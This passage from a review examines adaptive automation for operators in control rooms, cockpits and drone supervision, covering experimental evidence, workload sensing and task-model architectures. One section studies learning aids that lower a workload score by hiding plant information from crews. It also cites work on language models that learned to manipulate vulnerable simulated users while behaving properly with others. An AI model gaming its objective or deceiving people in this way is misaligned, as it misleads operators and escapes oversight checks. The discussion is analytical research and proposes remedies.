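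The other reason is that people differ. In one of the experiments that Saghafian and colleagues reviewed, more automation improved performance whether or not people were good at directing their attention, but those who were good at it preferred less automation so that they could keep more control. A timetable would treat everyone alike, as would a system that adapted only to the process.

### Whether a machine can tell

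To test premise 3, an experimenter has to separate the benefit of getting help from the benefit of getting it at the right moment. Many studies do not do this. In a 2007 experiment by Wilson and Russell, people controlled four simulated aircraft and got help when their physiological signals indicated a high workload. This improved their performance by 50% compared with no help, but O'Hara and Higgins point out that non-adaptive help might have worked just as well.

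Comparing adaptive automation with fixed automation is a better test, but it can also mislead. O'Hara and Higgins count a 2009 experiment led by Parasuraman as support for adaptive automation. Sixteen young adults supervised a simulated uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle in twelve five-minute missions. They had to identify targets, reroute the ground vehicle, answer radio calls and press a key whenever an icon on the map moved. In the fixed condition, an aid took over identifying targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements by then.

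In the second half of the mission, participants noticed about 58% of the movements with the adaptive aid, 43% with the fixed aid and 23% with no aid. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their workload at 24, 33 and 43 respectively. They also answered more questions about the situation correctly with either aid than without one, but the difference between the two aids was not significant.

Selecting whom to help cannot explain the gap between 43 and 58%, even though these results look excellent for adaptation. The adaptive aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, including all of those with a high workload. In these missions, participants received the same aid at the same moment and for the same time as in the fixed condition. Leaving out the participants who did not receive it did not change the results. It is not clear what explains the gap.

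Calhoun, Ward and Ruff (2011) also found better image analysis with adaptive than with fixed help in a simulation with several uncrewed aircraft. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) then tested whether any change in the automation might help by making people more alert. The level of automation changed with the participant's performance in one group and with the passage of time in the other. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance.

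That result is a warning, but it is not decisive. The first group went through significantly more changes than the second, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the method, and finding no significant difference does not prove that the two methods are equally good. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up with "yoked" participants, in which each person in the control group gets changes at the times that suited another participant.

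An older experiment had used this design. According to O'Hara and Higgins, Sebok and others (2003) had students do a tracking task while recording their brain activity. One group got help when the recordings indicated that their workload was rising. A yoked group got help on the same schedule, whatever their own workload, and a third group got it at random times. The first group tracked better than the other two and reported a lower workload. This is the cleanest evidence for premise 3, because the first group and the yoked group differed only in whether the help fitted the person receiving it. But it is a single experiment on a simple task, and whether such measurements work outside a laboratory is a separate question.

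How accurate a machine has to be depends on what its mistakes cost. Take fixed automation as the baseline. Suppose that an adaptation is right with probability *p* and then gains *G*, that a wrong one loses *L*, and that every change costs *C* because the operator has to adjust to it. Adapting pays on average if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *C*, which is the same as *p* > (*L* + *C*) / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose the right page saves the pump crew 60 seconds, the wrong page wastes 60 seconds, and any change of page takes 5 seconds to absorb. The system must then be right at least 54% of the time to save time on average. If the wrong page sends the crew after the wrong fault and wastes four minutes, the system must be right about 82% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an accuracy that is good enough for rearranging a display may be far too low for starting a pump. Premise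 3 therefore cannot be judged without the losses in premise 4.

### What changeovers cost

Changing who does a task takes effort, both when the operator gives it up and when the operator takes it back. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance*, Hancock (2013) considers this effort one reason that switching a task back and forth is problematic as a long-term strategy.

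Even a small change can be disruptive. In 2007, Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi had students play the video game Tetris with an aid that sometimes showed where the falling block would land. Performance fell and workload rose both when the aid appeared and when it disappeared, apparently because each change interrupted the students while they were rotating the block in their heads. O'Hara and Higgins note that the changes followed a timetable, so some of them may have come at a bad time. A system that could recognise a bad time would avoid some of this disruption.

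The damage from a handover sometimes appears later. *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation* describes simulated flights in which longer automation cycles made tracking worse overall but did not affect fuel management or system monitoring. In the 15 seconds after each spell of automation, though, the length of the cycle made no difference to tracking. An experiment that examines only the first few seconds after a change can therefore miss later damage.

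Reinerman-Jones and others (2011) reported a more serious problem for the argument. Students carried out reconnaissance with a simulated ground vehicle, and more automation helped them at both low and high task load. But the switching that comes with adaptive automation made their performance worse at high task load, which is when an adaptive system is most likely to step in. If the help is useful at every level of load and the switching is harmful at high load, it would be better to leave the automation on.

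A similar experiment the year before, by Cosenzo and others, gave more support to adaptation. When the load rose, students' threat detection declined less with adaptive than with fixed automation, though it held up equally well with no automation. When the load fell again, the adaptive group did better than both other groups. O'Hara and Higgins call the two experiments mixed evidence, which seems right. Probably the most one can say is that changes should be few and that a system should, if it can, step in before the operator is overloaded.

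### What bad advice costs

In Layton, Smith and McCoy's experiment, thirty airline pilots replanned flights around bad weather with different versions of a planning tool. In some versions, the pilots sketched routes themselves and the computer worked out the consequences. In another, the computer proposed a route. Some pilots accepted its proposal even when it was poor, while pilots who had to work out a route themselves were more likely to see its flaws. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the effect, because replanning flights around weather is part of an airline pilot's job. Seeing the computer's answer early seems to have changed how the pilots examined the problem.

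Students showed the same tendency in a study by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008), where they used an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. Any automation produced better results than manual work, and the more of the job it did, the better the results. But when the aid was wrong, students followed it in about half of the cases where they could have. They did this about equally often whether the aid only offered a diagnosis or also carried out the repair once they approved it. Requiring the operator's approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears.

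Defenders of adaptive systems can reply that all advice has this problem, including advice from fixed automation, so it should not count specially against adaptation. That is partly fair, but an adaptive system offers its advice when it estimates that the operator is busy, which is when the operator has the least time to check it. The pump crew might catch a bad recommendation at step 73 on a quiet shift, but accept the same one a minute after the trip. A better reply is to change the form of the help. Layton and colleagues discuss "cooperative" systems, which are designed to work with the person's problem-solving instead of replacing it. Such a system might let the pilot sketch a route first and then warn that the route crosses a storm. This gives up some of the speed that made the aid attractive.

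### When the automation itself fails

Wickens and others (2010) did a meta-analysis of experiments on what happens when automation fails, and Onnasch and others (2014) extended it to 18 studies. Both use the "degree of automation", which rises as the automation does more of a task and as it moves from gathering information towards choosing and carrying out actions. O'Hara and Higgins say the result supports the familiar trade-off between routine performance and the response to failure. The losses when automation fails are tolerable at low degrees of automation but become serious beyond a certain point. Onnasch and others place that point roughly where automation moves from analysing information for people to selecting their actions.

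The experiments behind these results mostly used automation that stayed at one level, whereas an adaptive system moves up and down this scale. Supporters say time at lower levels keeps people in practice and aware of what the automation does, so the system can use high levels when they are needed. Critics can say that the system will be at its highest level when the operator is busiest, so if it failed then, the operator would be both overloaded and unaware of what the automation was doing.

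Deciding between them requires an experiment in which the automation fails. O'Hara and Higgins searched for studies that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with such failures and found one, the 1996 engine-monitoring experiment. Its result favours the supporters. However, it tested whether people detected failures, not whether they recovered from them, and the ten minutes of practice took place during an ordinary part of the flight. It did not examine an automation failure during an emergency, with the automation performing most of the tasks.

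### Automation changes the work

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to how the whole argument is framed. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at" and "machines are better at", as in Fitts's list. They argue that a machine never takes over part of a job and leaves the rest unchanged, as such lists assume. Automation creates new tasks and new ways to fail, and people then change how they work to suit it. In their view, designers should focus less on who does what and more on how people and machines can work together.

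This applies especially to adaptive automation. If a system takes over control of the boiler's water level when the operator is busy, the operator loses that task but must now keep track of whether the system has taken over and work out what it will do next. Operators may also learn what triggers the help and change their behaviour to get it or avoid it. A designer who counts only the minutes saved on the old tasks will miss these effects.

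Experiments answer part of the objection. In the better studies above, which measured several tasks at once, participants performed better overall with an adaptive system, and that result already includes the effort of keeping track of it. But the experiments were too short to show slow changes in how people work. The 1996 volunteers flew for an hour and a half, and the 2009 participants supervised vehicles for an hour in total. Crews who used an adaptive system every day for a year might come to rely on it in ways that no participant had time to develop.

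### The pooled results

The largest recent attempt to add up the gains and losses is a meta-analysis by Johnson (2025) in *Teaming With Technology*, which covers 35 studies published since 2000. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 64% of people without it. Positive values are improvements, so a positive value for workload means lower workload.

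| Outcome | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not stated, but wider |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

Taken at face value, these figures support premise 4. The gains are moderate, and none of the intervals Johnson gives includes zero. But there are good reasons to discount these figures.

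The most important limitation is that Johnson pools studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and studies that compared it with manual work. Almost any useful automation reduces workload compared with manual work, so some of the effect must come from automation and not from adaptation. O'Hara and Higgins, who separated the two comparisons, thought that adaptive automation was likely to lower workload compared with manual work but raise it compared with fixed automation. The 2009 experiment found the opposite, so this is not a firm rule, but it shows how much the answer can depend on the baseline.

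The meta-analysis also counts systems that change only when the operator asks, so it does not isolate systems that make their own judgements. The "safety" outcome consists largely of substitutes such as awareness scores and responses to simulated failures, because laboratory studies seldom have real accidents to count. Johnson planned to report how much the results varied between studies, but the paper gives no figures for this and does not list the 35 studies, so readers cannot tell whether most found a small benefit or a few found a large one and the rest found none. Johnson does mention that people completed their main task faster or more accurately in only about half of the studies.

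Johnson's summary also makes at least one of the underlying studies look better than the original paper does. Johnson writes that intermediate and adaptive automation improved performance in Kaber and Endsley's experiment compared with fully manual or fully automatic control. But Kaber and Endsley reported that low-level automation gave the best performance on the main task, and that the better awareness at intermediate levels did not improve performance.

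Saghafian and colleagues did not calculate a pooled effect and were more cautious. Six of their 14 papers were about cars and five about aerospace, and they judged that they could not yet tell whether adaptive automation is effective across all contexts. That reading of the evidence is sensible and compatible with the argument, which requires only that adaptation do better in some kinds of work.

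### From student volunteers to working crews

Most participants in the studies that O'Hara and Higgins reviewed were students with little training, working alone at simplified desktop simulations. A nuclear control room has hundreds of displays and alarms, and its crew are professionals who have trained together and can call on maintenance and engineering staff. Professionals also approach tasks and decisions differently from novices. Adaptive help could therefore be less valuable to them, because they have their own ways of managing a heavy workload, such as postponing what can wait. Changes could also be more disruptive, because they would interrupt an expert's routine. We can't tell from the student experiments which effect is larger.

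Some studies have used more experienced people. Itoh and Inagaki (2014) put skilled drivers in a moving simulator and had them change lanes when another car was in the way. Taking over the steering prevented collisions better than sounding an alert or stiffening the wheel, but drivers liked it least. This supports adaptation for an emergency that lasts a second or two, when a person may have no time to respond to advice. However, the study did not compare adaptive automation with fixed automation. Trials of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an associate system for helicopters, used professional crews and came closer to real missions, but they tested a whole set of aids at once.

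Evidence from industry is scarcer still. *Adaptive Automation: status of research and future challenge* (Bernabei and Costantino, 2024) reviewed 181 documents and found that many of the experiments would be hard to reproduce in industry and that practical applications in manufacturing were rare. The adaptive systems that O'Hara and Higgins found in nuclear plants and plant designs all changed only on an operator's command, so they provide no evidence about systems that initiate changes themselves.

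The argument is therefore strongest for one person supervising several uncrewed vehicles on a screen. The work comes in surges, the simulations resemble the real job reasonably well, and several experiments have compared adaptive with fixed automation. Premise 2 is well supported for this work, and premise 4 has moderate support over sessions of an hour or two. Premise 3 is weaker, since the best test of it used a simple tracking task and the clearest test with uncrewed vehicles found no advantage over a timer. There is decent evidence from cockpits that occasionally handing a monitoring task back to people helps them notice failures, but very little evidence for control rooms. In the one study of a reactor shutdown that O'Hara and Higgins describe, graduate students worked with automation that changed on a timetable. With more automation, they performed better and had a lower workload, but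 were less aware of the situation.

This work barely tests Premise 1, because an adaptive aid in a laboratory faces only situations that the experimenters scripted. The experimenters are usually also the people who built the aid.

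## Measuring the operator, and how help changes the measurement

Most of the measurements a machine could use to tell when an operator needs help are noisy and vary from person to person. Even with better sensors, a system that watches the operator can mistake the effect of its own help for the end of the emergency, because help that works makes the operator look less busy.

### Five classes of trigger

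Feigh and colleagues sort triggers into five classes by where the information comes from. The examples in the table are from the power plant at step 74.

| Class | What the system watches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A request, or a measurement of the person | The operator presses a "hold routine prompts" key |
| System | The state or mode of the machinery | Pump A stops |
| Environment | Conditions and events outside the plant | A storm threatens the power line |
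| Task or mission | Progress towards a goal | The crew reaches step 74 |
| Time or place | The clock, or a position | The shift enters its tenth hour |

A stopped pump is easy to detect, but it triggers the same help for a fresh crew and an exhausted one. Task triggers require the system to know what the operator is working on, preferably without asking. SEDAR, a program for roof designers, inferred the task from the objects they picked in its menus. Feigh and colleagues report that researchers see limited use for time alone as a trigger, although timetables did surprisingly well in some of the experiments above.

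The simplest way to trigger help is for the operator to request it, but making the request is itself a task. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had students track a target, manage fuel and watch gauges. Some could press a key to automate the tracking for ten seconds. Others got the automation at the same times without asking. The students who had to ask rated their workload at 73 out of 100, against 61 for the others, and managed the fuel worse. Those who pressed the key most often also tracked worst, though this may only mean that struggling students asked for more help.

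### Ending an adaptation

According to Feigh and colleagues, earlier work focused more on what should start an adaptation than on what should end it, even though unexpected autopilot disengagements had caused aviation accidents.

If help starts late, the operator continues a task unaided for a while, but if it ends early, the operator has to resume a task that he or she may have stopped following. Suppose the system took over control of the boiler's water level while the crew dealt with the pumps. If it returns control in the fourth minute, the operator gets a falling level and a valve in an unfamiliar position, with four minutes left.

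The condition that started the help is often a poor guide to when it should end. Pump A will stay stopped until someone has cleaned the strainer, which may be hours after the crew last needed help. A high workload reading can end the help too early, since it can disappear soon after the help arrives. A better ending condition describes what the operator needs before taking over. For the water level, the help might end once pump B is running, the level has been normal for two minutes, and the operator has confirmed being ready.

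### Signs of a loaded operator

Performance is the easiest sign to measure, because a system can count missed signals or time the operator's responses without putting any sensors on the person. The adaptive aid in the 2009 uncrewed-vehicle experiment worked this way. But performance can drop late, because skilled operators may keep it up by working harder until they have no spare capacity. Bailey and colleagues also point out that in many complex jobs people think hard while doing very little that a machine can observe.

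Physiological signals are available even when the operator is doing nothing visible. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages on the scalp. Software measures the signal's strength in different frequency bands and can also pick out the brain's response to one event, such as a tone. Part of that response, the P300, peaks roughly 300 milliseconds after the event and tends to shrink when another task takes up the person's attention.

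*Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) reviews the early evidence on such responses. In 1994, Humphrey and Kramer distinguished two levels of workload with 90% accuracy using 1 to 11 seconds of data. But in a flight simulator study by Fowler the same year, the size of the P300 was not strongly related to how well people flew. Natani and Gomer also could not reproduce their own earlier finding.

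Mental effort tends to raise heart rate and reduce its beat-to-beat variation, but climbing stairs also affects both. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light. The same task may also show up mainly in brain activity for one person and in heartbeat for another. For these reasons, Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues combined brain, heart and eye measures while 14 airline pilots flew a simplified hour-long task (*Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, 2026).

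A cognitive model simulates how someone perceives, remembers and acts, so it can estimate the operator's state without measuring the person. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) simulates a driver with ACT-R, an established cognitive model that works in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. An algorithm condenses the simulated behaviour into a much smaller model, and a solver searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever this simplified driver does. If none exists, the designers refine the driver model or give the automation more actions to choose from.

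Hajnorouzi and colleagues use their model during design, but a system could also run such a model while the operator works, feeding it the same alarms to predict how far behind the operator has fallen. Because the model describes a typical operator, it cannot detect that a particular operator slept badly without other information.

### Brain signals in a control loop

In the 1990s, researchers at NASA and Old Dominion University connected the EEG directly to the automation. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) compared several formulas for measuring how engaged a person was in a task. The best formula divided the strength of the beta band, associated with alertness, by the combined strength of the alpha and theta bands, associated with rest and drowsiness.

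They chose the formula by its behaviour in a feedback loop. Under negative feedback, the system automated a task when engagement rose and returned it to the operator when engagement fell. Under positive feedback, it did the reverse. Prinzel and colleagues explain that an index that really responds to the task should swing in short, regular cycles under negative feedback and in longer, more variable ones under positive feedback. These researchers therefore took regular oscillation as a sign that the measurement worked.

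The original system responded to whether the index was rising or falling, so it could automate a task for someone who was barely engaged just because the latest reading was slightly higher than the last. A later version compared the index with the person's average from a baseline period.

Prinzel and colleagues tested that version with 36 students, who tracked a target with a joystick and counted high tones. The system recalculated the index every two seconds from the last 20 seconds of EEG. For twelve students, their own EEG switched the tracking between manual and automatic. Another twelve each got the same switching schedule as one student in the first group, and the last twelve got a similar number of switches at random times. Each student did a 16-minute trial under each type of feedback.

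| Group | Average tracking error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Own brain signals | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Another person's schedule | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random schedule | 10.45 | 88.5 |

The tracking advantage came from the negative-feedback trials, as the theory predicts. The design is so similar to that of the 2003 experiment described earlier that the two may report the same data, and they should probably count as one result.

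Bailey and colleagues used the same index with more tasks and did not get this result. Of the 36 students they analysed, half had their own EEG switch the tracking task and half got borrowed schedules. The two groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, monitoring or workload. The one sign of a benefit was among students whose attitudes suggested they would trust automation too readily. They were less aware of their instruments than the other students on a borrowed schedule, but about as aware when their own EEG did the switching. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it weakens the best evidence that a machine can time its help to suit the person.

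Wilson and Russell's 2007 experiment with simulated uncrewed aircraft gives that idea more support. A neural network estimated each person's workload from the physiological signals. Performance improved more when the experimenters set the difficulty level that triggered help individually than when they used the group's average. Help triggered at individual levels also improved performance more than help given at random times, which partly answers the objection that any help might have worked as well.

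### New people and new days

An experimenter can spend an hour fitting a workload detector to one volunteer, but a control room needs a detector that works for different crews on different days. Researchers test for this by training a model on data from everyone except one person and testing it on that person, or by recording the same people again on another day.

Performance often drops in these tests. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026), which covers air traffic controllers among others, attributes this partly to EEG signals differing so much between people that a model may learn features that identify the person instead of the workload. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) found that facial movements reflected load within each person but transferred poorly to others. The best accuracy on people the model had not seen was 52.9%, using facial movement and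 task performance together. Task performance alone gave 51.3%, so facial movement added only 1.6 percentage points.

EEG readings also drift from day to day. In *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026), every model did worse on a session recorded on a different day, with balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on each category) ranging from 0.541 to 0.770. The models were detecting whether passengers had perceived a danger, so these results don't show how well a workload detector would do.

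Models can transfer well to new people. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* cites an EEG model that was right 82.6% of the time on new pilots in simulated flight. But much of the research uses small groups in simulators. An earlier in-flight helicopter study listed in *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress During Real Flight* had only two test pilots. That paper tests its own models on pilots left out of the training data.

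Even 82.6% accuracy is modest for a control room. It barely exceeds the roughly 82% that the pump crew's system needed when a wrong page set the crew back four minutes, and it applies only to detecting whether the crew is overloaded. The system must still choose the right page. With one reading every 20 seconds, a detector with this accuracy would be wrong about 31 times an hour.

### Help lowers the reading

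*From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) describes a problem that would remain even with perfect sensors. Help changes the demands on the operator, so measurements of the operator no longer reflect the full demand of the situation. A system that relies on these measurements could hand work back when it is still more than the operator can handle.

This happens, for example, in a hypothetical system that measures workload from 0 to 100, starts helping when the reading reaches 70, and stops when it falls below 60. The help reduces the workload by 25 points. After pump A trips, the operator's workload would be 80 without help. The system starts helping and the reading falls to 55, so the help stops. Nothing has changed at the pump, so the reading returns to 80 and the help starts again.

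The system behaves differently at other levels of demand.

| Demand without help | Reading with help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | Help never starts |
| 75 | 50 | Help switches on and off |
| 80 | 55 | Help switches on and off |
| 90 | 65 | Help stays on |

Oddly, the system is steady in the worst emergency and unstable in a moderate one. To see why, call the demand *D*, the starting threshold *S*, the stopping threshold *E* and the size of the help *H*. Help starts when *D* ≥ *S* and stops when *D* − *H* < *E*. The system keeps switching if both are true, which means that

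*S* ≤ *D* < *E* + *H*.

Here, that is any demand from 70 up to, but not including, 85. The range disappears only if *E* + *H* ≤ *S*, or

*S* − *E* ≥ *H*.

The gap between the thresholds for starting and stopping help must therefore be at least as large as the effect of the help. If help starts at a score of 70 and lowers the score by 25 points, it should stop at 45 or lower. Engineers call such a gap hysteresis. Miller and Dorneich suggest hysteresis as one way to design display changes, though they do not work out how large the gap should be.

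A gap of 25 points between the starting and stopping thresholds only offsets the help's effect on the reading. With a stopping threshold of 45, the help ends when demand falls below 70, the same level at which it began, so any noise will start the switching again. If each reading can be off by 5 points in either direction, the gap must grow by another 10 points, which lowers the stopping threshold to 35. The help may then continue until demand is as low as 55, and the operator may have too little to do during that time. A designer could instead add the 25 points back to the reading whenever the help is on, but this also requires knowing how much the help lowers the reading.

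That number is hard to know. Grouping the alarms might lower a new operator's reading by 35 points and an experienced operator's by 5. For the new operator, a system that stops at 45 would again switch on and off at any demand from 70 up to 80. Help can also make things worse. If the system opens the wrong page and adds 10 points, a demand of 72 becomes a reading of 82. The system then keeps the page open until the demand falls below 35, because it counts the 10 points it added as part of the operator's need for help.

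NASA's loop used the person's baseline as both thresholds, leaving no gap between them. Under negative feedback, it switched the tracking task about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds. But it also switched the task about 51 times under positive feedback, where a perfect signal would have tended to hold it in one mode. Much of the switching therefore probably came from ordinary EEG fluctuations, and only some from the effect of the help.

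Such rapid switching does not always harm performance. Prinzel and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which nine people tracked a target better when control switched every 15 seconds than when it switched every 30 or 60. But they rated the workload higher, and their brain responses suggested they were working harder. Someone who takes back a tracking task can see at once where the target is, whereas an operator who takes back a half-finished pump changeover has to find out what the system has already done, and the system might take control again before the operator finishes.

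### Estimating the demand from the task

The instability arises because the system measures how busy the operator is now. Before withdrawing help, it should estimate how busy the operator would be without that help. It can base this estimate on the state of the plant and a list of the remaining work.

Suppose that four minutes after the trip, the crew still has to start pump B (60 seconds), steady the water level (120 seconds), and brief a technician (30 seconds). They have 240 seconds left for 210 seconds of work, so withdrawing the system's help would leave a margin of only 30 seconds. Grouping the alarms may make the operator look calmer, but it does not reduce the 210 seconds. If the system is controlling the water level, it still counts those 120 seconds, because the operator would have to take over that work if the system withdrew. Once pump B is running and the level is steady, only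 the 30-second briefing remains, and the system can withdraw.

Some evidence suggests that task information also predicts workload better than measurements of the operator do. *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction* trained a model on professional helicopter pilots in realistic simulated flights. The model's average score was 0.836, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and operational data predicted workload better than physiological signals did. In the study of facial movements, task performance also predicted a new person's load better than the face did. These comparisons depend on how researchers label workload, because operational data have an unfair advantage if high workload is defined by what the aircraft is doing.

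Task estimates also don't account for fatigue, so they can show the same 210 seconds of work for a rested operator and for one at the end of a night shift. An unrecorded closed valve would also make the 60-second estimate for pump B badly wrong. Miller and Dorneich recommend adding physiological measurements to a model of the task, which seems right. In the pump example, signs of strain could start the help early, and the list of remaining work could determine when it was safe to stop helping.

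Miller and Dorneich also argue that the system should not always aim to keep the load even, because some tasks ought to make people work hard. In the minutes after a pump trip, a reading of 80 may show that the operator is paying proper attention.

### Systems that learn to lower the score

So far, the designers have chosen the rules. A system could also learn by trial and error which help to give, but it would need a score to learn from. Miller and Dorneich propose that systems learn about individual operators, perhaps simply from which display changes each operator accepts or rejects. That would be a good way to discover that one operator dislikes grouped alarms. But a system can also reduce rejections by making its changes hard to notice, or making them when the operator is too busy to object.

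Scoring a learning system on low measured workload is just as risky. Suppose that in the ten minutes before the pump trip, the system can either show the crew that the feedwater valve is steadily opening or hide it. If it shows the drift, the crew investigates at a load of 55 for ten minutes, prevents the trip, and spends the next eight minutes at 30. If it hides the drift, the load stays at 30 for ten minutes, then the pump trips and the load rises to 80 for eight minutes.

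If the score covers only the first ten minutes, hiding the drift gives a lower load than showing it, 30 against 55. Over all 18 minutes, showing it gives the lower average, about 44 against 52. Even the longer scoring period fails if only one such drift in four leads to a trip and the load otherwise stays at 30, because hiding the drift then averages about 36. The system can learn to hide drifts without any concept of deception, just by repeating whatever lowered the score.

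Krueger, Maharaj and Leike describe the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). A learning system's outputs can change its later inputs, as when a news feed changes what its readers want to read. Designers often assume that the system will not exploit this, especially if they train it to maximize only its immediate reward. They test this assumption with a small game in which one action slightly lowers the immediate reward but raises the reward at the next step. A learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should never choose that action.

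Some learners did choose it. The incentive appeared when the researchers added an outer layer of training that ran several learners side by side and copied the more successful ones. Each learner still optimised only its present reward, but selection favoured those whose earlier actions had made later rewards easier to get. In a simple simulation of content recommendation, strong versions of this method improved their scores partly by changing the users. A supplier could recreate this by accident if it ran ten versions of an adaptive display in ten control rooms and kept those with the lowest workload readings.

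Later work found related behaviour in more realistic models. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders trained for long-term engagement, which have an incentive to change users' preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that were trained on approval from simulated users and learned to manipulate the vulnerable ones. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

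All of these experiments used simulated users. The experiments with real operators described above did not test for this problem, because their systems could not learn what to show. NASA's loop followed a fixed rule, and Wilson and Russell's network learned to recognise high workload but not to choose the help. Miller and Dorneich report that few associate programmes had the money to add learning. The simulations show that a learning system can acquire this behaviour, but not how often it would do so in a cockpit or control room. Pilots and operators might notice missing information sooner than a simulated user does, at least if they have another instrument to check against.

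Researchers have proposed ways to remove the incentive. Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from changes it had caused, and the learners then passed the test. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes that designers mark part of the world as "delicate" and train the system so that it gains nothing by influencing that part.

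This second remedy is hard to apply to an adaptive aid, because the aid's purpose is to influence the operator. Designers would have to let the system change how busy the operator is without letting it reduce what the operator knows about the plant to get a better score. Workload and knowledge are hard to separate, because hiding an alarm changes both. A simpler precaution is to leave workload and overrides out of the score and use results that the display cannot make look better than they are, such as how early the crew finds a fault that trainers have planted in a simulator.

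## Architectures for reasoning about tasks, intentions and plans

To estimate how much work the pump crew still has to do, a system needs an explicit record of the crew's tasks and a way to tell which one the crew is doing now. Designers have provided these in several ways, each of which fails differently. The four most important design choices are how the system represents context, how it infers the operator's intent, how it chooses its next action, and what can veto that action.

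The table compares five common designs. Real systems often combine them.

| Design | Context | Operator's intent | Next action | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task model | Facts about the world, plus a network of possible tasks | Matches the operator's actions to tasks in the network | Scores different ways to share out tasks and fill displays | Options approved in advance, and the operator's override |
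| Belief-desire-intention agent | A set of beliefs | Needs an added component | Commits to a plan that suits its beliefs and goals | New beliefs that make the plan pointless or impossible |
| Planner with a world model | The current state, plus models of actions and surroundings | Usually receives the goal from a person | Searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal | Failed checks on the plan or the next step |
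| Cognitive model | The simulated operator's perception and memory | Predicts what a typical operator would do | Supplies forecasts to another component | None of its own |
| Language-model agent | Text, including instructions, documents and readings | Interprets what the operator writes, says or does | Generates it, often after written reasoning | Needs a separate gate |

### The Pilot's Associate

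The Pilot's Associate was one of the first large systems intended to assess the situation, plan tactics, infer what the pilot was trying to do, and choose what to display. From the mid-1980s, the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas about $40 million each to develop a version for single-seat fighters.

Lockheed's version joined five expert systems. According to *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020), the systems exchanged data correctly when the team first connected them, but each followed its own strategy, so together they gave the pilot conflicting advice. A power plant could have the same problem if an alarm aid directed the crew to pump A's strainer while a procedure aid kept prompting them to start step 75.

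The team solved this with a plan and goal graph, a shared record of the possible plans and the goals they serve. All the components worked from this graph, so their advice served the same goals. The graph also linked the machine's planning to the pilot's apparent intent. Miller and Dorneich found such shared models useful during development too, because engineers and pilots could discuss the design in terms of tasks. They add that projects that built components separately and integrated them only at the end rarely did well.

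Brachman and colleagues judge that the Pilot's Associate did not succeed, because gaps in the technology prevented its delivery to pilots. For example, it had no general way to reason about geometry, so it could not reliably recognise an aircraft's manoeuvre and predict where it would lead. Miller and Dorneich are more favourable, noting that both teams had completed a simulated full mission by 1991 and that associate technology was going into the F-22 fighter. However, their source for the F-22 is a company's website, and Miller had worked on most of the associate programmes. The two accounts are compatible, since a programme can fail to deliver its product and still produce useful parts. The most useful part seems to have been the plan and goal graph.

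### Inside the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army took up the idea in the 1990s with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an $80 million programme for attack and scout helicopters with two pilots. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) explains why the pilots' work suited a task model. Missions change quickly, but the Army has procedures for most situations and trains its pilots thoroughly in them. Designers could therefore list the pilots' tasks in advance, which would be much harder to do for a student searching the web, for example.

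The helicopter already had advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment, each serving a single function. The associate was a software layer that coordinated this equipment around the crew's tasks. Miller's example of how it worked is a two-minute episode in which a crew flying towards its objective meets an unexpected threat.

The context model holds the system's current beliefs about the aircraft and the world. One module combines data from different sensors and radio links into a single picture. Other modules assess what an enemy's movement or a fault in the aircraft means for the mission. Six planners use these assessments to make suggestions, such as routes, attack positions and sensor settings.

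**The task network** contains every task the crew can perform in the aircraft, along with alternative ways to perform each one. Before take-off, the mission plan goes into a version of the network made for that flight. Each task has start and completion conditions, so the network can track which tasks are active, finished or expected. In the example, when the sensors detect the threat, the network activates the task "Actions on Contact", which includes manoeuvring to avoid detection, scanning the threat and reporting it.

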